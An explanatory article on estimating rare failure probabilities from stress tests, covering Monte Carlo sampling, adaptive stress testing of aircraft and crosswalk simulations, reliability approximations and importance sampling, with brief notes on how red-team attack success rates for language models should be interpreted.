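# Estimating Rare-Failure Probabilities from Stress-Test Samples

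## What is a failure probability, and what does a stress test measure?

A system's failure probability is the chance that it fails in a single use, when conditions occur as often as they do in ordinary operation. A use can be one car ride, one encounter between two aircraft or one answer from a language model. Engineers mostly estimate this probability in simulation, because real failures of a mature system are too rare and too damaging to wait for. A stress test instead searches for conditions under which the system fails, and it produces a collection of failures. Estimating the failure probability from that collection takes further statistical work, because the search selects dangerous conditions rather than typical ones.

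### A car, a pedestrian and noisy sensors

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual set-up. A system under test, such as the driving software of a car, runs in a simulated environment. Disturbances are the random inputs that the system does not control, such as sensor noise, another driver's action or the weather. The testers treat the system as a black box, meaning they feed in disturbances and watch the result without reasoning about the software inside.

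A common example is a car approaching a pedestrian at a crosswalk. In *Interpretable Safety Validation for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), the car starts 35 metres from the crossing at 11.7 metres per second, and the pedestrian starts 4 metres from the middle of the car's lane, walking towards it at 1.5 metres per second. Without braking, the car would reach the crossing after three seconds. By then the pedestrian would be half a metre past the middle of the lane, still in front of the car, so the software has to detect the pedestrian and stop the car.

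*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) uses nearly the same scene and specifies its disturbances. At every time step, the simulator takes six random numbers per pedestrian: two for the pedestrian's acceleration and four for errors in the car's measurements of their position and velocity. All six come from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero, so on average the pedestrian's velocity stays constant and the measurements are correct. A run lasts up to 100 steps, so it uses up to 600 random numbers per pedestrian.

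Write x for the whole sequence of disturbances in a run. The nominal distribution p gives the probability of each sequence in actual use. It comes from data or from expert judgement, and how far to trust it is a large question in itself. The failure set F holds every sequence that makes the system fail. The failure probability is then

μ = P(X in F), where X is a random sequence from p,

or, in words, the total probability that p gives to the failure set.

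μ depends on what we decide to include in F. Corso and colleagues give the example of a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same moment. Koren and colleagues counted every collision at the crosswalk, though they blamed the pedestrian for the crash in two of their three scenes. They suggest counting only collisions for which the car is responsible, which would shrink F and lower μ without any change to the software. For language models, a human or automatic judge has to label each answer as harmful or not. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that a stricter judge produces a higher harm rate for the same model.

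The probability of a whole sequence builds up one step at a time. If sₜ is the state of the scene at step t (where everyone is and how fast they are moving), then

p(x) = p(x₁ | s₁) × p(x₂ | s₂) × p(x₃ | s₃) × …

with one factor for each time step. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, write a longer product, with further factors for the starting state, the sensor readings, the system's own choices and the way the scene evolves. Those factors drop out when every run starts from the same position and the disturbances account for all the randomness. That is the case at Koren's crosswalk, where the same disturbances always replay the same run. For a language model the disturbances can be the sampled tokens (the word fragments that the model puts out one after another), and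 each factor is the probability of the next token given the text so far.

A stripped-down crosswalk shows the arithmetic. Suppose the car gets eight looks at the crossing before it is too late to brake. Each look misses the pedestrian with probability 0.1, independently of the others, and the car brakes only after two detections. It therefore hits the pedestrian when seven or eight looks miss. Of the 256 possible sequences of hits and misses, nine are in the failure set:

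- Eight sequences contain exactly one detection. Each has probability 0.1⁷ × 0.9 = 9 × 10⁻⁸.
- One sequence contains no detection at all. Its probability is 0.1⁸ = 10⁻⁸.

Adding up the nine gives μ = 7.3 × 10⁻⁷, a little under one in a million.

### Finding a failure, finding the likeliest one, and estimating μ

Corso and colleagues distinguish three testing tasks that people often confuse. In falsification, testers look for any disturbance sequence that makes the system fail. In most-likely-failure analysis, they look for the sequence in F with the highest probability under p, as in Koren and colleagues' adaptive stress testing. In failure probability estimation, they estimate μ.

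In the eight-look crosswalk example, falsification succeeds if it finds any of the nine failure sequences. A search that pushes the disturbances to extremes may well return the least probable one, in which every look misses. The most likely failure is any of the eight sequences with a single detection, which each have a probability of 9 × 10⁻⁸. The failure probability is about eight times as large because it counts all nine sequences, and it is the only one of these results that can be used to predict how many crashes to expect.

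The share of stress-test runs that fail depends heavily on how the testers chose the disturbances, so it can't be read as the failure frequency under p. *Interpretable Safety Validation for Autonomous Vehicles* doubles the standard deviations of the disturbances in one test of the crosswalk to get more failures. In the simplest case, the car crashes whenever one Gaussian noise term exceeds 4.75 standard deviations, which happens about once in a million runs under p. With the standard deviation doubled, the threshold is only 2.38 standard deviations out, and the car crashes about once in 115 runs. The failure rate rises by a factor of nearly 9,000 even though the software is the same. Similarly, Kaur argues that a language model's harm rate in an evaluation depends on the model together with the way of eliciting harm, the scoring rule, the threat model and the sampling protocol, and that changing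 any of the last four changes the rate even if the model stays the same.

Testers can correct for the doubled standard deviation because they know exactly how they skewed the disturbances. This correction is called importance sampling. But first, it helps to know why they skew the disturbances at all, when running the system under p would give μ directly.

### What plain sampling costs

Small failure probabilities matter when a system is used many times. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports from the state regulator's data that the robotaxi company Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026. Suppose, for illustration, that some serious failure had a probability μ of 10⁻⁶ per ride. The expected number of failures, which is the number of rides times μ, would be about 1.5 in that month and 18 in a year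 at the same pace. A test of 10,000 simulated rides would have a 99% chance of showing no such failures.

Monte Carlo sampling is the direct way to estimate μ. The tester draws n independent disturbance sequences from p, runs the system on each, and divides the number of failures by n. On average this gives the right answer, however small μ is. The trouble is the spread. A single run comes out as 1 (failure) with probability μ and 0 otherwise, so it has variance μ(1−μ), and the average of n runs has variance μ(1−μ)/n. Taking the square root and dividing by μ gives the relative error, the standard deviation of the estimate as a fraction of the true value:

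relative error = √((1−μ) / (nμ))

When μ is small, this is close to 1/√(nμ), where nμ is the expected number of failures. So the accuracy depends on the number of failures and hardly at all on the number of safe runs. A relative error of 10% requires about 100 failures, which takes about 10⁸ runs when μ = 10⁻⁶. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (Monteiro, Morio and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule that, for a probability near 10⁻ʳ, an error of 10% requires 10ʳ⁺² samples.

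Whether 10⁸ runs is too many depends on the simulator. When failures are rare, nearly every run reaches the end of its time horizon, as *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control* (2026) notes, so 10⁸ runs of 100 steps each require about 10¹⁰ simulator steps. If a run takes one second, 10⁸ runs take about three years on one machine or a little over a day on a thousand. That is feasible for a toy crosswalk but not for the industrial simulations that Monteiro and colleagues consider, which can take up to several days of computing time.

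A relative error of 10% is also a fairly loose standard, since roughly a third of estimates will miss by more than that. For a stricter standard, *Rare-Event Simulation of Outage Probability in GSC/MRC Systems under Rician Fading* (2025), a paper on wireless links, calculates that estimating a probability of 10⁻⁹ to within 5% with 95% confidence takes 1.54 × 10¹² samples.

With too few runs, an estimate of a small failure probability is likely to be zero, and otherwise it is far too high. *Bayesian Sequential Quantum Amplitude Estimation for Rare-Event Structural Failure Probability* (2026) reports 30 Monte Carlo estimates of a failure probability of about 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, each from 4,000 samples. About 96.7% of them, or 29 of the 30, had no failures and so came out as zero. The reported average of 0.033 failures per estimate implies that the remaining one had a single failure. One failure in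 4,000 samples gives an estimate of 2.5 × 10⁻⁴, about 17 times too high. The method is right on average, but with 4,000 samples it cannot give an estimate close to the true probability.

### When no run fails

Zero failures in n runs still carry some information about μ. If the failure probability were U, the chance of n independent runs without a failure would be (1−U)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving gives the largest failure probability that the clean record does not rule out at the 95% level:

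U = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the formula, for n above 30, to surgeons who reported operations without complications. A surgeon with 100 such operations can claim only that the complication rate is below 3%.

Corso and colleagues give a bound for the same situation from Hoeffding's inequality, a general result about averages. Showing that μ is below one in a thousand at the 95% level takes about 1.8 million clean runs with this bound, but only 2,995 with the exact calculation.

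| Failure probability | Runs to expect one failure | Runs for 10% relative error | Clean runs for a 95% bound at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 1,000 | about 100,000 | about 3,000 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1 million | about 100 million | about 3 million |
| 10⁻⁹ | 1 billion | about 100 billion | about 3 billion |

The last column lists fewer runs than the one before it because a bound is a weaker result than an estimate. After three million runs without a failure, μ could be just under 10⁻⁶, a thousandth of that, or zero. A system also has to be much safer than the target to be likely to pass the test. One with μ exactly 10⁻⁶ passes only 5% of the time, and one that is ten times safer still fails at least once in about a quarter of such tests.

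The usual test sets for language models are far too small to measure rates of rare harms. AdvBench, a public benchmark that Kaur examines, has 520 prompts. Even on the generous assumption that the prompts are independent draws from real use, a model that gave no harmful answers could still have a harm rate of 0.57%. Kaur also compares a model with a harm rate of one in 1,000 to one with half that rate. The first is 0.77 times as likely as the second to give no harmful answers on the benchmark, so that result is hardly evidence of which rate a model has.

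Trials can easily fail to be independent. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) warns against counting several pages of one bank statement, or several invoices from one supplier's template, as separate trials, because the true uncertainty is then larger than the formula gives. A thousand crosswalk runs that all reuse one recording of sensor noise would have the same problem.

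The 3/n bound also requires that the runs be drawn from p. It does not apply to a search algorithm that tries a thousand times to cause a crash and fails, because those runs are not draws from p. The search may have covered all the dangerous conditions, which would be much more reassuring than a bound of 3/1,000, or it may have tried only harmless ones. A Stanford AI Lab overview of these methods lists as an open problem how confident we can be that a system is safe when a search finds no failure.

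## Why does finding the worst case not give the failure probability?

Adaptive stress testing, the method behind Koren's crosswalk results, searches for the "worst case", which here means the most likely failure rather than the most damaging one. The search returns a single disturbance sequence and gives little information about the other failing sequences, whose probabilities also add to the failure probability μ.

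### How adaptive stress testing searches

*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) sets up the search as a Markov decision process, a standard model of sequential decisions. At each step an agent observes the current state, picks an action and receives a numerical reward. The next state depends only on the current state and the action. Here the agent is the search algorithm and its actions are the disturbances, such as the pedestrian's next movement or the next sensor error, which would otherwise be left to chance.

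The reward has three parts:

- At every step before the end, the agent receives log p(xₜ | sₜ), the logarithm of the nominal density of the disturbance it picked. Unlikely disturbances therefore cost it more.
- If the run ends in failure, the agent receives a fixed bonus, which can be zero.
- If the run ends safely, the agent pays a penalty equal to the miss distance, for instance how far apart two aircraft were at their closest.

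Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying densities, so the total reward of a failing run is the log density of its whole path plus the bonus. The eight-look crosswalk shows why the last two parts are necessary. Each missed look adds ln 0.1 = −2.30 to the total, and each detection adds ln 0.9 = −0.11. A run with eight detections totals −0.84, while the most likely failure totals −16.22, the logarithm of 9 × 10⁻⁸. Without a penalty, the agent would choose the safe run. A penalty of 100 for every run without a crash lowers the safe run's total to −100.84. The most likely failure then has the highest total, above the −18.42 of the failure with no detections.

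The search can then use any reinforcement learning algorithm, meaning one that learns by trial and error which actions bring high total reward. Lee and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search. Their aircraft software was a compiled program whose internal state the agent could not observe, so the agent picked seeds for the simulator's random number generator. The same seeds always produce the same disturbances, so a list of seeds identifies a state, and the search can return to that state by replaying the list.

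Each pass of the tree search simulates one complete run. At states already in the tree, the algorithm picks the seed with the highest score, which is the average total reward that has followed that seed plus a bonus for rarely tried seeds. Occasionally it adds a new seed. When it reaches a state outside the tree, it adds that state and finishes the run with random seeds, which amounts to drawing the remaining disturbances from p. It then updates the averages along the path. When the search ends, it returns the best run it found.

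Koren and colleagues added a second solver, deep reinforcement learning. A neural network takes the state of the scene as input and outputs the mean of a Gaussian distribution, from which the algorithm draws the next disturbance. Training shifts the network towards disturbances that led to higher rewards. Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026) list a few of the several solvers that followed in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*. They use a network with a memory of earlier observations, because their agent can observe only part of the ship simulator's state. The agent steers several other ships at once to cause a collision with a vessel that has a collision-avoidance system.

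### Two experiments: aircraft and a crosswalk

Lee and colleagues tested a prototype of ACAS X, a system that monitors nearby aircraft and instructs pilots to climb or descend to avoid a collision. They drew the starting positions of 100 two-aircraft encounters from a statistical model of US radar data. The disturbances were the pilots' own manoeuvres. The sensors had no noise, and pilots obeyed every instruction after a fixed delay of five seconds for the first and three seconds for later ones. The tree search ran 2,000 passes from each starting position, with up to 50 one-second steps per pass.

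The search found a near mid-air collision in 18 of the 100 encounters. In one of them, the two aircraft crossed in altitude after one pilot had received an instruction but before that pilot reacted to it. By the time the pilot began to climb, the other aircraft was already above. The near-collision came 36 seconds into the encounter, and the path had a probability density of 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸.

Koren and colleagues compared the two solvers on three crosswalk scenes. Two scenes have a single pedestrian, who starts 2 metres from the middle of the car's lane in one and 4 metres in the other. The third has two pedestrians on opposite sides. The driving software ignores anyone who has not yet stepped into the road. Both solvers found a collision in every scene. In the table, a reward closer to zero means a more likely path.

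| Scene | Tree search: simulator steps | Tree search: reward | Deep learning: simulator steps | Deep learning: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian, 2 m | 491 million | −131 | 0.8 million | −62 |
| One pedestrian, 4 m | 1.85 million | −38 | 0.8 million | −1.7 |
| Two pedestrians | 1.61 billion | −161 | 1 million | −52 |

The step counts make tree search look slower than it was, because Koren and colleagues multiplied the average for one run by 100 to allow for repeated runs. A single tree search in the 4-metre scene took about 18,500 steps, far fewer than deep learning took. The rewards are more informative, because they show that deep learning found a more likely collision in all three scenes, so tree search had not found the most likely failure in any of them. Deep learning may not have found it either, since each solver returns only the most likely failure it came across.

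Either solver therefore returns a path to failure and a score. In the aircraft study, the score includes the log density of the path. Koren and colleagues instead used a stand-in based on the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how many standard deviations a set of disturbances lies from its mean. A tester can rank paths by these scores, but they are not log densities, so the density has to be calculated from the path and p.

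### A density is not a probability

When disturbances are continuous, any single path has probability zero. Its density is a probability per unit of disturbance, so it changes with the units. Suppose each of the 36 steps in the aircraft encounter had involved one random vertical speed, measured in feet per second. Converting those speeds to metres per second would multiply the density by 3.28 at every step, raising it from 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸ to about 20. Lee and colleagues therefore call the density an "unnormalized measure of likelihood". When disturbances are discrete, as with sampled tokens, the path has a real probability, which is a lower bound on μ, though possibly a very loose one.

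To get from a density to a probability, we need to know how much of the surrounding space also leads to failure. For example, let a run use n independent disturbances, each a standard Gaussian (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The density at a point then depends only on its distance from the origin and shrinks as that distance grows, so the most likely failure is the one nearest the origin. Suppose a perfect search finds that failure at distance 4.

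If the failure set is a half-space, meaning everything beyond a flat boundary, only the component of the disturbances perpendicular to that boundary matters. μ is then the chance that one standard Gaussian exceeds 4, which is 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ for any n. If the failure set is instead everything at distance 4 or more from the origin, μ is the chance that a chi-square variable with n degrees of freedom (the squared distance) is at least 16, so it grows quickly with n.

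| Number of disturbances | Density at the nearest failure | μ if failure is a half-space | μ if failure is everything at distance 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 10 | 3.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.10 |
| 100 | 4.1 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | almost exactly 1 |

Within each row, the search would return the same distance and the same density for both systems, yet with ten disturbances one system fails about 3,000 times as often as the other. The failure probability μ could be even lower than it is for the half-space. If the failure set were a tiny region at distance 4, μ could be arbitrarily close to zero.

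In *Rare event estimation with sequential directional importance sampling (SDIS)*, Cheng, Papaioannou and colleagues (2022) write μ as the average, over all directions from the origin, of the chance that a random disturbance in that direction lies beyond the failure boundary. This chance depends on the distance to the boundary, and the most likely failure gives that distance in only one direction. For the half-space, the boundary is further away in every other direction, and half of the directions never reach it, whereas for the sphere the distance is 4 in all directions.

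The example also shows that the most likely failure can differ greatly from the failures that occur in use. A random draw of n standard Gaussians typically lies about √n from the origin, or 10 when n is 100. If the failure region is a half-space, a typical failing run has one disturbance component slightly above 4 and ordinary noise in the other 99. In the most likely failure, those 99 are all exactly zero, which never happens with real sensors. Koren and colleagues consider it an advantage that deep learning found crosswalk paths with almost no sensor noise, whereas tree search left small errors at every step. This is an advantage for a search that maximises density, but it also makes the paths less typical.

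### The failure rate of a search depends on the search

The search managed to steer the aircraft into a near-collision from 18 of 100 starting positions, with 2,000 attempts at each. That 18% is not the failure probability, which is the share of encounters that go wrong when pilots fly as the model expects. Lee and colleagues also quote results from plain simulation of nearly six million encounters, based on the same encounter model but a later version of the software. The probability of a near mid-air collision there was 1.7 × 10⁻⁴, about a thousandth of 18%.

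The first figure also grows with the computing budget. In a separate test, Lee and colleagues gave tree search and plain Monte Carlo sampling the same amount of computing time on 100 encounters. Tree search found more near-collisions as the time increased, even though the software under test stayed the same. Plain sampling found none at any budget they tried.

Comparisons between two systems are somewhat more reliable, but the size of the difference still depends on the search. Lee and colleagues compared ACAS X with its predecessor, TCAS, by searching for encounters in which one system fails and the other does not. From 2,700 starting positions each way, the search found 28 near-collisions for ACAS X and 39 for TCAS, or 39% more. The 28 came from 10 starting positions and the 39 from 22, so counted by starting position, TCAS did more than twice as badly. In the plain simulations, TCAS's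 probability of a near-collision was 25% higher. All of these figures favour ACAS X, as Lee and colleagues point out. Only the last one measures how much safer ACAS X is under p, and the search was not designed to match it, since it ignores encounters in which both systems fail.

Red-team testing of language models has the same difficulty. Red-teamers try to make a model produce harmful answers, and they usually report an attack success rate, the fraction of attacks that worked. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that such a rate estimates a quantity that the testers define. Like the harm rates that Kaur discusses, it depends on the testing procedure as well as the model. Changing only how the testers combine several attempts into one result can change the rate enormously. If a single attempt succeeds 2% of the time and attempts are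 independent, an attacker who needs only one success in 50 attempts will succeed 64% of the time against the same model. Chouldechova and colleagues liken comparing such mismatched rates to a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. Neither the 2% nor the 64% is the chance that an ordinary user receives a harmful answer, because ordinary users mostly do not send attack prompts.

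### When a search finds nothing

The aircraft search found no near-collision in 82 of its 100 encounters. Lee and colleagues state that in such a case it is uncertain whether a near-collision was impossible from that starting position or the algorithm missed one. In their timing test, longer searches found more near-collisions, which suggests that at least some of the 82 were search failures.

The 3/n rule does not apply to a search, so when a search finds no failure, it would help to know how thoroughly it explored. Corso and colleagues write that a system is deemed safe if no failure turns up "after adequate exploration of the space of possible disturbances". Sitorus and colleagues adopt this definition but refer only to "a finite exploration". This omits the important condition that the exploration be adequate, since even a search that tries only three disturbances is finite.

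Adequacy is hard to establish, though. Corso and colleagues describe one measure, dispersion, which is the radius of the largest ball in the space of disturbances that contains no tested point. They note that it is difficult to compute in many dimensions. It is also difficult to make small. Koren's crosswalk uses up to 600 random numbers per pedestrian, and testing every combination of just a high and a low value for each would take 2⁶⁰⁰ runs, or about 4 × 10¹⁸⁰.

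Kaur asks how often the search would have succeeded if the system had been unsafe. If a red-teaming procedure breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, a failed attack is nine times as likely against a safe model as against an unsafe one, which is decent evidence of safety. If the procedure instead breaks 85% of safe models, the ratio falls to 1.5, and if it breaks 90% of both, a failed attack is no evidence of safety. These rates are illustrative, and testers rarely know them for a real search. Even when they do, the result only helps distinguish safe systems from unsafe ones. It bounds μ only if the testers have defined "unsafe" in terms of μ and measured how well the search does against such systems.

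### When the most likely failure does give an estimate

The distance-4 example barely constrains μ because it assumes nothing about the shape of the failure set. Structural engineers have long assumed a shape in order to estimate failure probabilities from the most likely failure.

The first-order reliability method begins by converting the disturbances into independent standard Gaussians. It then finds the nearest failure, at distance β from the origin, and treats the failure boundary as flat at that point. The estimate is

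μ ≈ Φ(−β),

where Φ(−β) is the chance that a standard Gaussian falls below −β. This is exact for a half-space. With β = 4 it gives 3.2 × 10⁻⁵.

The second-order method also takes account of how the boundary bends. Tong and Stadler (2022), in *Large deviation theory-based adaptive importance sampling for rare events in high dimensions*, give a version that can be written as

μ ≈ exp(−β²/2) / (β√(2π)) × (1 − βκ₁)^(−1/2) × (1 − βκ₂)^(−1/2) × …

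with one factor for each of the n − 1 directions along the boundary. Each κ is the curvature in that direction, positive where the boundary bends around the origin and negative where it bends away. A boundary that bends around the origin stays close to it over a wider area, so each positive κ raises the estimate.

A third approximation comes from large deviation theory, the study of how quickly probabilities shrink as events become more extreme. It uses a rate function I, which for standard Gaussians is half the squared distance from the origin. The approximation is μ ≈ exp(−I), with I evaluated at the most likely failure. If that failure is at distance 4, this gives exp(−8) ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻⁴.

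The table applies all three to systems with ten disturbances and the nearest failure at distance 4. In the middle row, the safe disturbances fill a ball of radius 8 whose centre is 4 from the origin, so the boundary is gently curved. Each κ is then 1/8 and each of the nine factors is √2, so together they multiply the estimate by 23.

| Failure set | True μ | exp(−I) | First-order | Second-order |
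|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-space | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Outside the off-centre ball of radius 8 | 6.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.6 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Everything at distance 4 or more | 0.10 | 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | undefined |

For the gently curved boundary, the first-order estimate is 20 times too low, while the second-order estimate is within 20% of the truth. On the sphere around the origin, βκ equals 1 in every direction, so the second-order formula divides by zero. The formula requires a single boundary point that is strictly nearer to the origin than its neighbours, but all points on this sphere are equally near.

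Tong and Stadler point out a subtler weakness of the exp(−I) approximation. The theory guarantees only that the ratio of log μ to −I approaches 1 as failures become rarer. For a half-space at distance 4, the logarithm is off by 23% and the estimate is 11 times too high. At distance 10, the logarithm is off by 6%, but the estimate is 25 times too high. So the relative error in the logarithm can shrink while the relative error in the probability, which is what matters to a safety engineer, grows. The approximation is still useful for judging how fast μ falls as a system improves. Tong and Stadler also use the most likely failure as a starting point for sampling.

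All three methods require the search to have found the nearest failure, and Koren's two solvers gave different answers for it in every scene. The methods also count only the failure region around that one point, so they miss the probability of failure in other regions. The second-order method takes second derivatives of a measure of how close a run came to failure, so it needs that measure to be smooth, which rules out a simulator that reports only "crash" or "no crash".

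Curvature becomes a bigger problem as the number of disturbances grows. Tong and Stadler limit the computation by finding the few directions in which the boundary bends most and using them to guide their sampling. An estimate based on those directions alone could still be far off. With 600 disturbances there are 599 directions along the boundary, and if βκ were just 0.01 in each, the factors would together multiply the estimate by 20. Cheng and colleagues warn that first- and second-order methods have no guarantee of accuracy for highly nonlinear or high-dimensional problems, and a simulated drive with hundreds of sensor errors is usually both. But for a structure with a handful of random loads and a smooth response, these methods can give a good estimate from far fewer simulations than plain sampling would need.

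### What worst-case search is good for

Searching for likely failures finds design faults efficiently. In the 4-metre crosswalk scene, the pedestrian was hit after deviating only slightly from normal walking. Koren and colleagues traced the crash to the software ignoring people until they were in the road, and suggested extending its sensing range beyond the kerb. An engineer can act on this finding without knowing whether the crash happens once in a thousand approaches or once in a million.

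The aircraft study produced a similar case. Lee and colleagues also searched 100 encounters between three aircraft and found near-collisions in 25. In some of these, all three aircraft were instructed to follow the same climb rate, so they drew closer horizontally without gaining any vertical separation. This happened because the aircraft coordinated in pairs, and with three of them the messages could conflict. The ACAS X developers already knew of this weakness, and they and the TCAS developers were working on it.

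A single failure found by search also refutes a developer's claim that a system never fails in the simulator, provided the disturbances are physically possible. This is true however the search found the failure, and it does not depend on p. Anyone with the list of seeds can replay the failing run. Plain sampling could take millions of runs to produce the same counterexample.

A trained search agent can also be reused when the software changes. Sitorus and colleagues found that theirs remained effective after they replaced the ship's collision-avoidance system with another version. Developers could run such an agent on each new release to look for new faults. If it finds fewer collisions than before, the release may be safer, or the agent may be worse at finding faults in a system it was not trained on.

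## How do likelihood ratios turn biased samples into a probability?

Importance sampling estimates μ from test runs skewed towards failure. The tester draws disturbance sequences from a proposal distribution q instead of the nominal distribution p, then weights each failing run by the ratio of its probability under p to its probability under q. If a failing run is a thousand times more likely under q than under p, it counts as a thousandth of a failure.

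### The identity and the estimator

Write 1_F(x) for the failure indicator, which is 1 if the sequence x makes the system fail and 0 if it does not. The failure probability is the sum of p(x) over all failing sequences, and multiplying and dividing by q(x) leaves it unchanged:

μ = Σ 1_F(x) p(x)

μ = Σ 1_F(x) × (p(x) / q(x)) × q(x)

The second line is the average value of 1_F(X) w(X) when X comes from q, where w(x) = p(x)/q(x) is the likelihood ratio, or importance weight. The tester therefore draws n sequences from q, runs the system on each, and computes

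μ̂ = (1/n) × Σ 1_F(xᵢ) w(xᵢ)

This estimate is right on average for any n. For continuous disturbances, the sums become integrals, and p and q become densities. Their units cancel in the ratio, so the weighted average is a probability, unlike the density of a single path.

In the eight-look crosswalk, where the car crashes if seven or eight looks miss, let q raise the probability of a miss from 0.1 to 0.9. About 81% of runs now crash, and they come in two kinds:

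- Runs with one detection make up 38.3% of the total. Each has weight (0.1/0.9)⁷ × (0.9/0.1) = 9⁻⁶, or 1.9 × 10⁻⁶.
- Runs with no detection make up 43.0%. Each has weight (0.1/0.9)⁸ = 9⁻⁸, or 2.3 × 10⁻⁸.

Multiplying each share by its weight and adding the products gives 7.2 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁷ = 7.3 × 10⁻⁷, which is the true μ.

### Where q has to be positive

The identity has one condition, which Dubourg, Deheeger and Sudret (2011) state for structural failures: q may be zero only where p is zero or the system is safe. If q gives no probability to some failing sequences, they drop out of the second line, and the estimator's average becomes

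μ − (the probability under p of the failing sequences that q cannot produce).

The estimate is then too low on average, however many samples the tester draws. Suppose q makes every look at the crosswalk miss. Every run crashes and has weight 10⁻⁸ / 1, so the estimate is always 10⁻⁸, which is 73 times too low. Because the estimate never varies, its spread gives no sign of the error.

Safe sequences contribute zero, so they can be left out without biasing the estimate. But a tester rarely knows in advance which sequences are safe, so Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, recommends the "safe harbour" of choosing a q that is positive wherever p is.

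### The weight of a whole run

Both p and q build up a sequence one step at a time, so the weight of a run is a product of one ratio per step:

w(x) = p(x₁ | s₁)/q(x₁ | s₁) × p(x₂ | s₂)/q(x₂ | s₂) × …

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) expresses a language model's likelihood ratio as a product with one factor per sampled token. Each factor is the token's probability under the original model divided by its probability under the proposal model. Small differences accumulate because the factors are multiplied, so a factor of 1.05 at each of 100 tokens gives a weight of about 130, and a factor of 0.95 gives about 0.006.

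Runs can also differ in length, because a crash or an end-of-answer token stops them. The product then includes only the steps that took place. A University of Arizona course chapter, *Importance sampling*, adds that the decision to stop must depend only on what has happened so far.

The chapter's example is a random walk that starts at 0, with Gaussian steps of mean −1 and standard deviation 1. It stops when it falls below −5 or rises above 10, and the rare event is stopping at the top. A million plain simulations produced no such walk. The proposal changed the mean step to 0, so that the walk no longer drifts downwards. Each step of size ξ then has ratio exp(−ξ − 1/2), and a walk that stops at height X after M steps has weight

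w = exp(−X − M/2).

A walk that reaches 10.5 in 20 steps has weight 1.3 × 10⁻⁹. One that takes 60 steps has weight 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁸, because under p a walk that lasts that long almost always drifts down. Ten million weighted walks gave a probability estimate of 6.53 × 10⁻¹⁰, with an error margin of 1.5%. Plain simulation would need about 1.5 billion walks to produce one success on average.

The chapter calls this proposal far from optimal. The likely reason is that the weights in the formula depend heavily on M. If the mean step were +1 instead, the weight would be exp(−2X), so fast and slow walks that stop at the same height would count equally.

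### The ideal proposal

An estimator whose weighted samples all had the same value would have no error. Since their average is μ, that value would have to be μ. Every draw would have to fail, and every failing sequence would need weight p(x)/q(x) = μ. Solving for q gives

q*(x) = 1_F(x) p(x) / μ

The distribution q* is p restricted to the failure set and rescaled to sum to 1, so it keeps the failures in the same proportions as in use. A single sample from q* would give μ exactly.

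At the eight-look crosswalk, q* gives each of the eight one-detection sequences a probability of 9/73 and the no-detection sequence a probability of 1/73. Lipkis and Agogino (2023) point out in *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling* that the most likely failure, which adaptive stress testing searches for, is the peak of q*.

Using q* is difficult because its formula contains μ. *Multiscale Structural Reliability Analysis in high dimensions with Tensor Trains* (2026) notes that the unknown normalising constant "is in fact the target failure probability". A tester can draw from q* without knowing μ by running the system under p and keeping only the failures, but this takes 1/μ runs per sample on average. The weights also remain unknown, since they all equal μ.

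Building q* step by step runs into the same problem. Let g be the probability that a run will end in failure, given everything so far. The ideal proposal multiplies each disturbance's nominal probability by the ratio of g after the disturbance to g before it. At the crosswalk, no constant miss probability can reproduce this. The first look misses with probability 64/73, or 88%, but after one detection the miss probability rises to 100%, because the run can then fail only if every remaining look misses.

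With eight looks, g is easy to calculate, but with a language model it requires summing over every possible continuation. Before the first token, g equals μ. Yang and colleagues count about 10⁴⁷ ten-token sequences for GPT-2 Small, an early model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

Practical proposals therefore approximate q*. The best proposal changes slightly if the sampled disturbances do not fully determine the outcome. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) sample maths questions from templates, and a language model may answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time. If g(x) is the chance of failure on question x, no choice of q removes all the variance, and a short calculation shows that the variance is smallest when q is proportional to p(x)√g(x). Kim and colleagues give p(x)g(x) as the best choice, which is exact only if every g(x)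 is 0 or 1. They score each question by a majority vote over several answers, which tends to push g(x) towards 0 or 1.

### Scarce failures and uneven weights

A real proposal can fall short of q* in two ways: too few of its samples fail, or the failing samples have very unequal weights. The estimator's variance is the sum of two terms, one for each of these problems.

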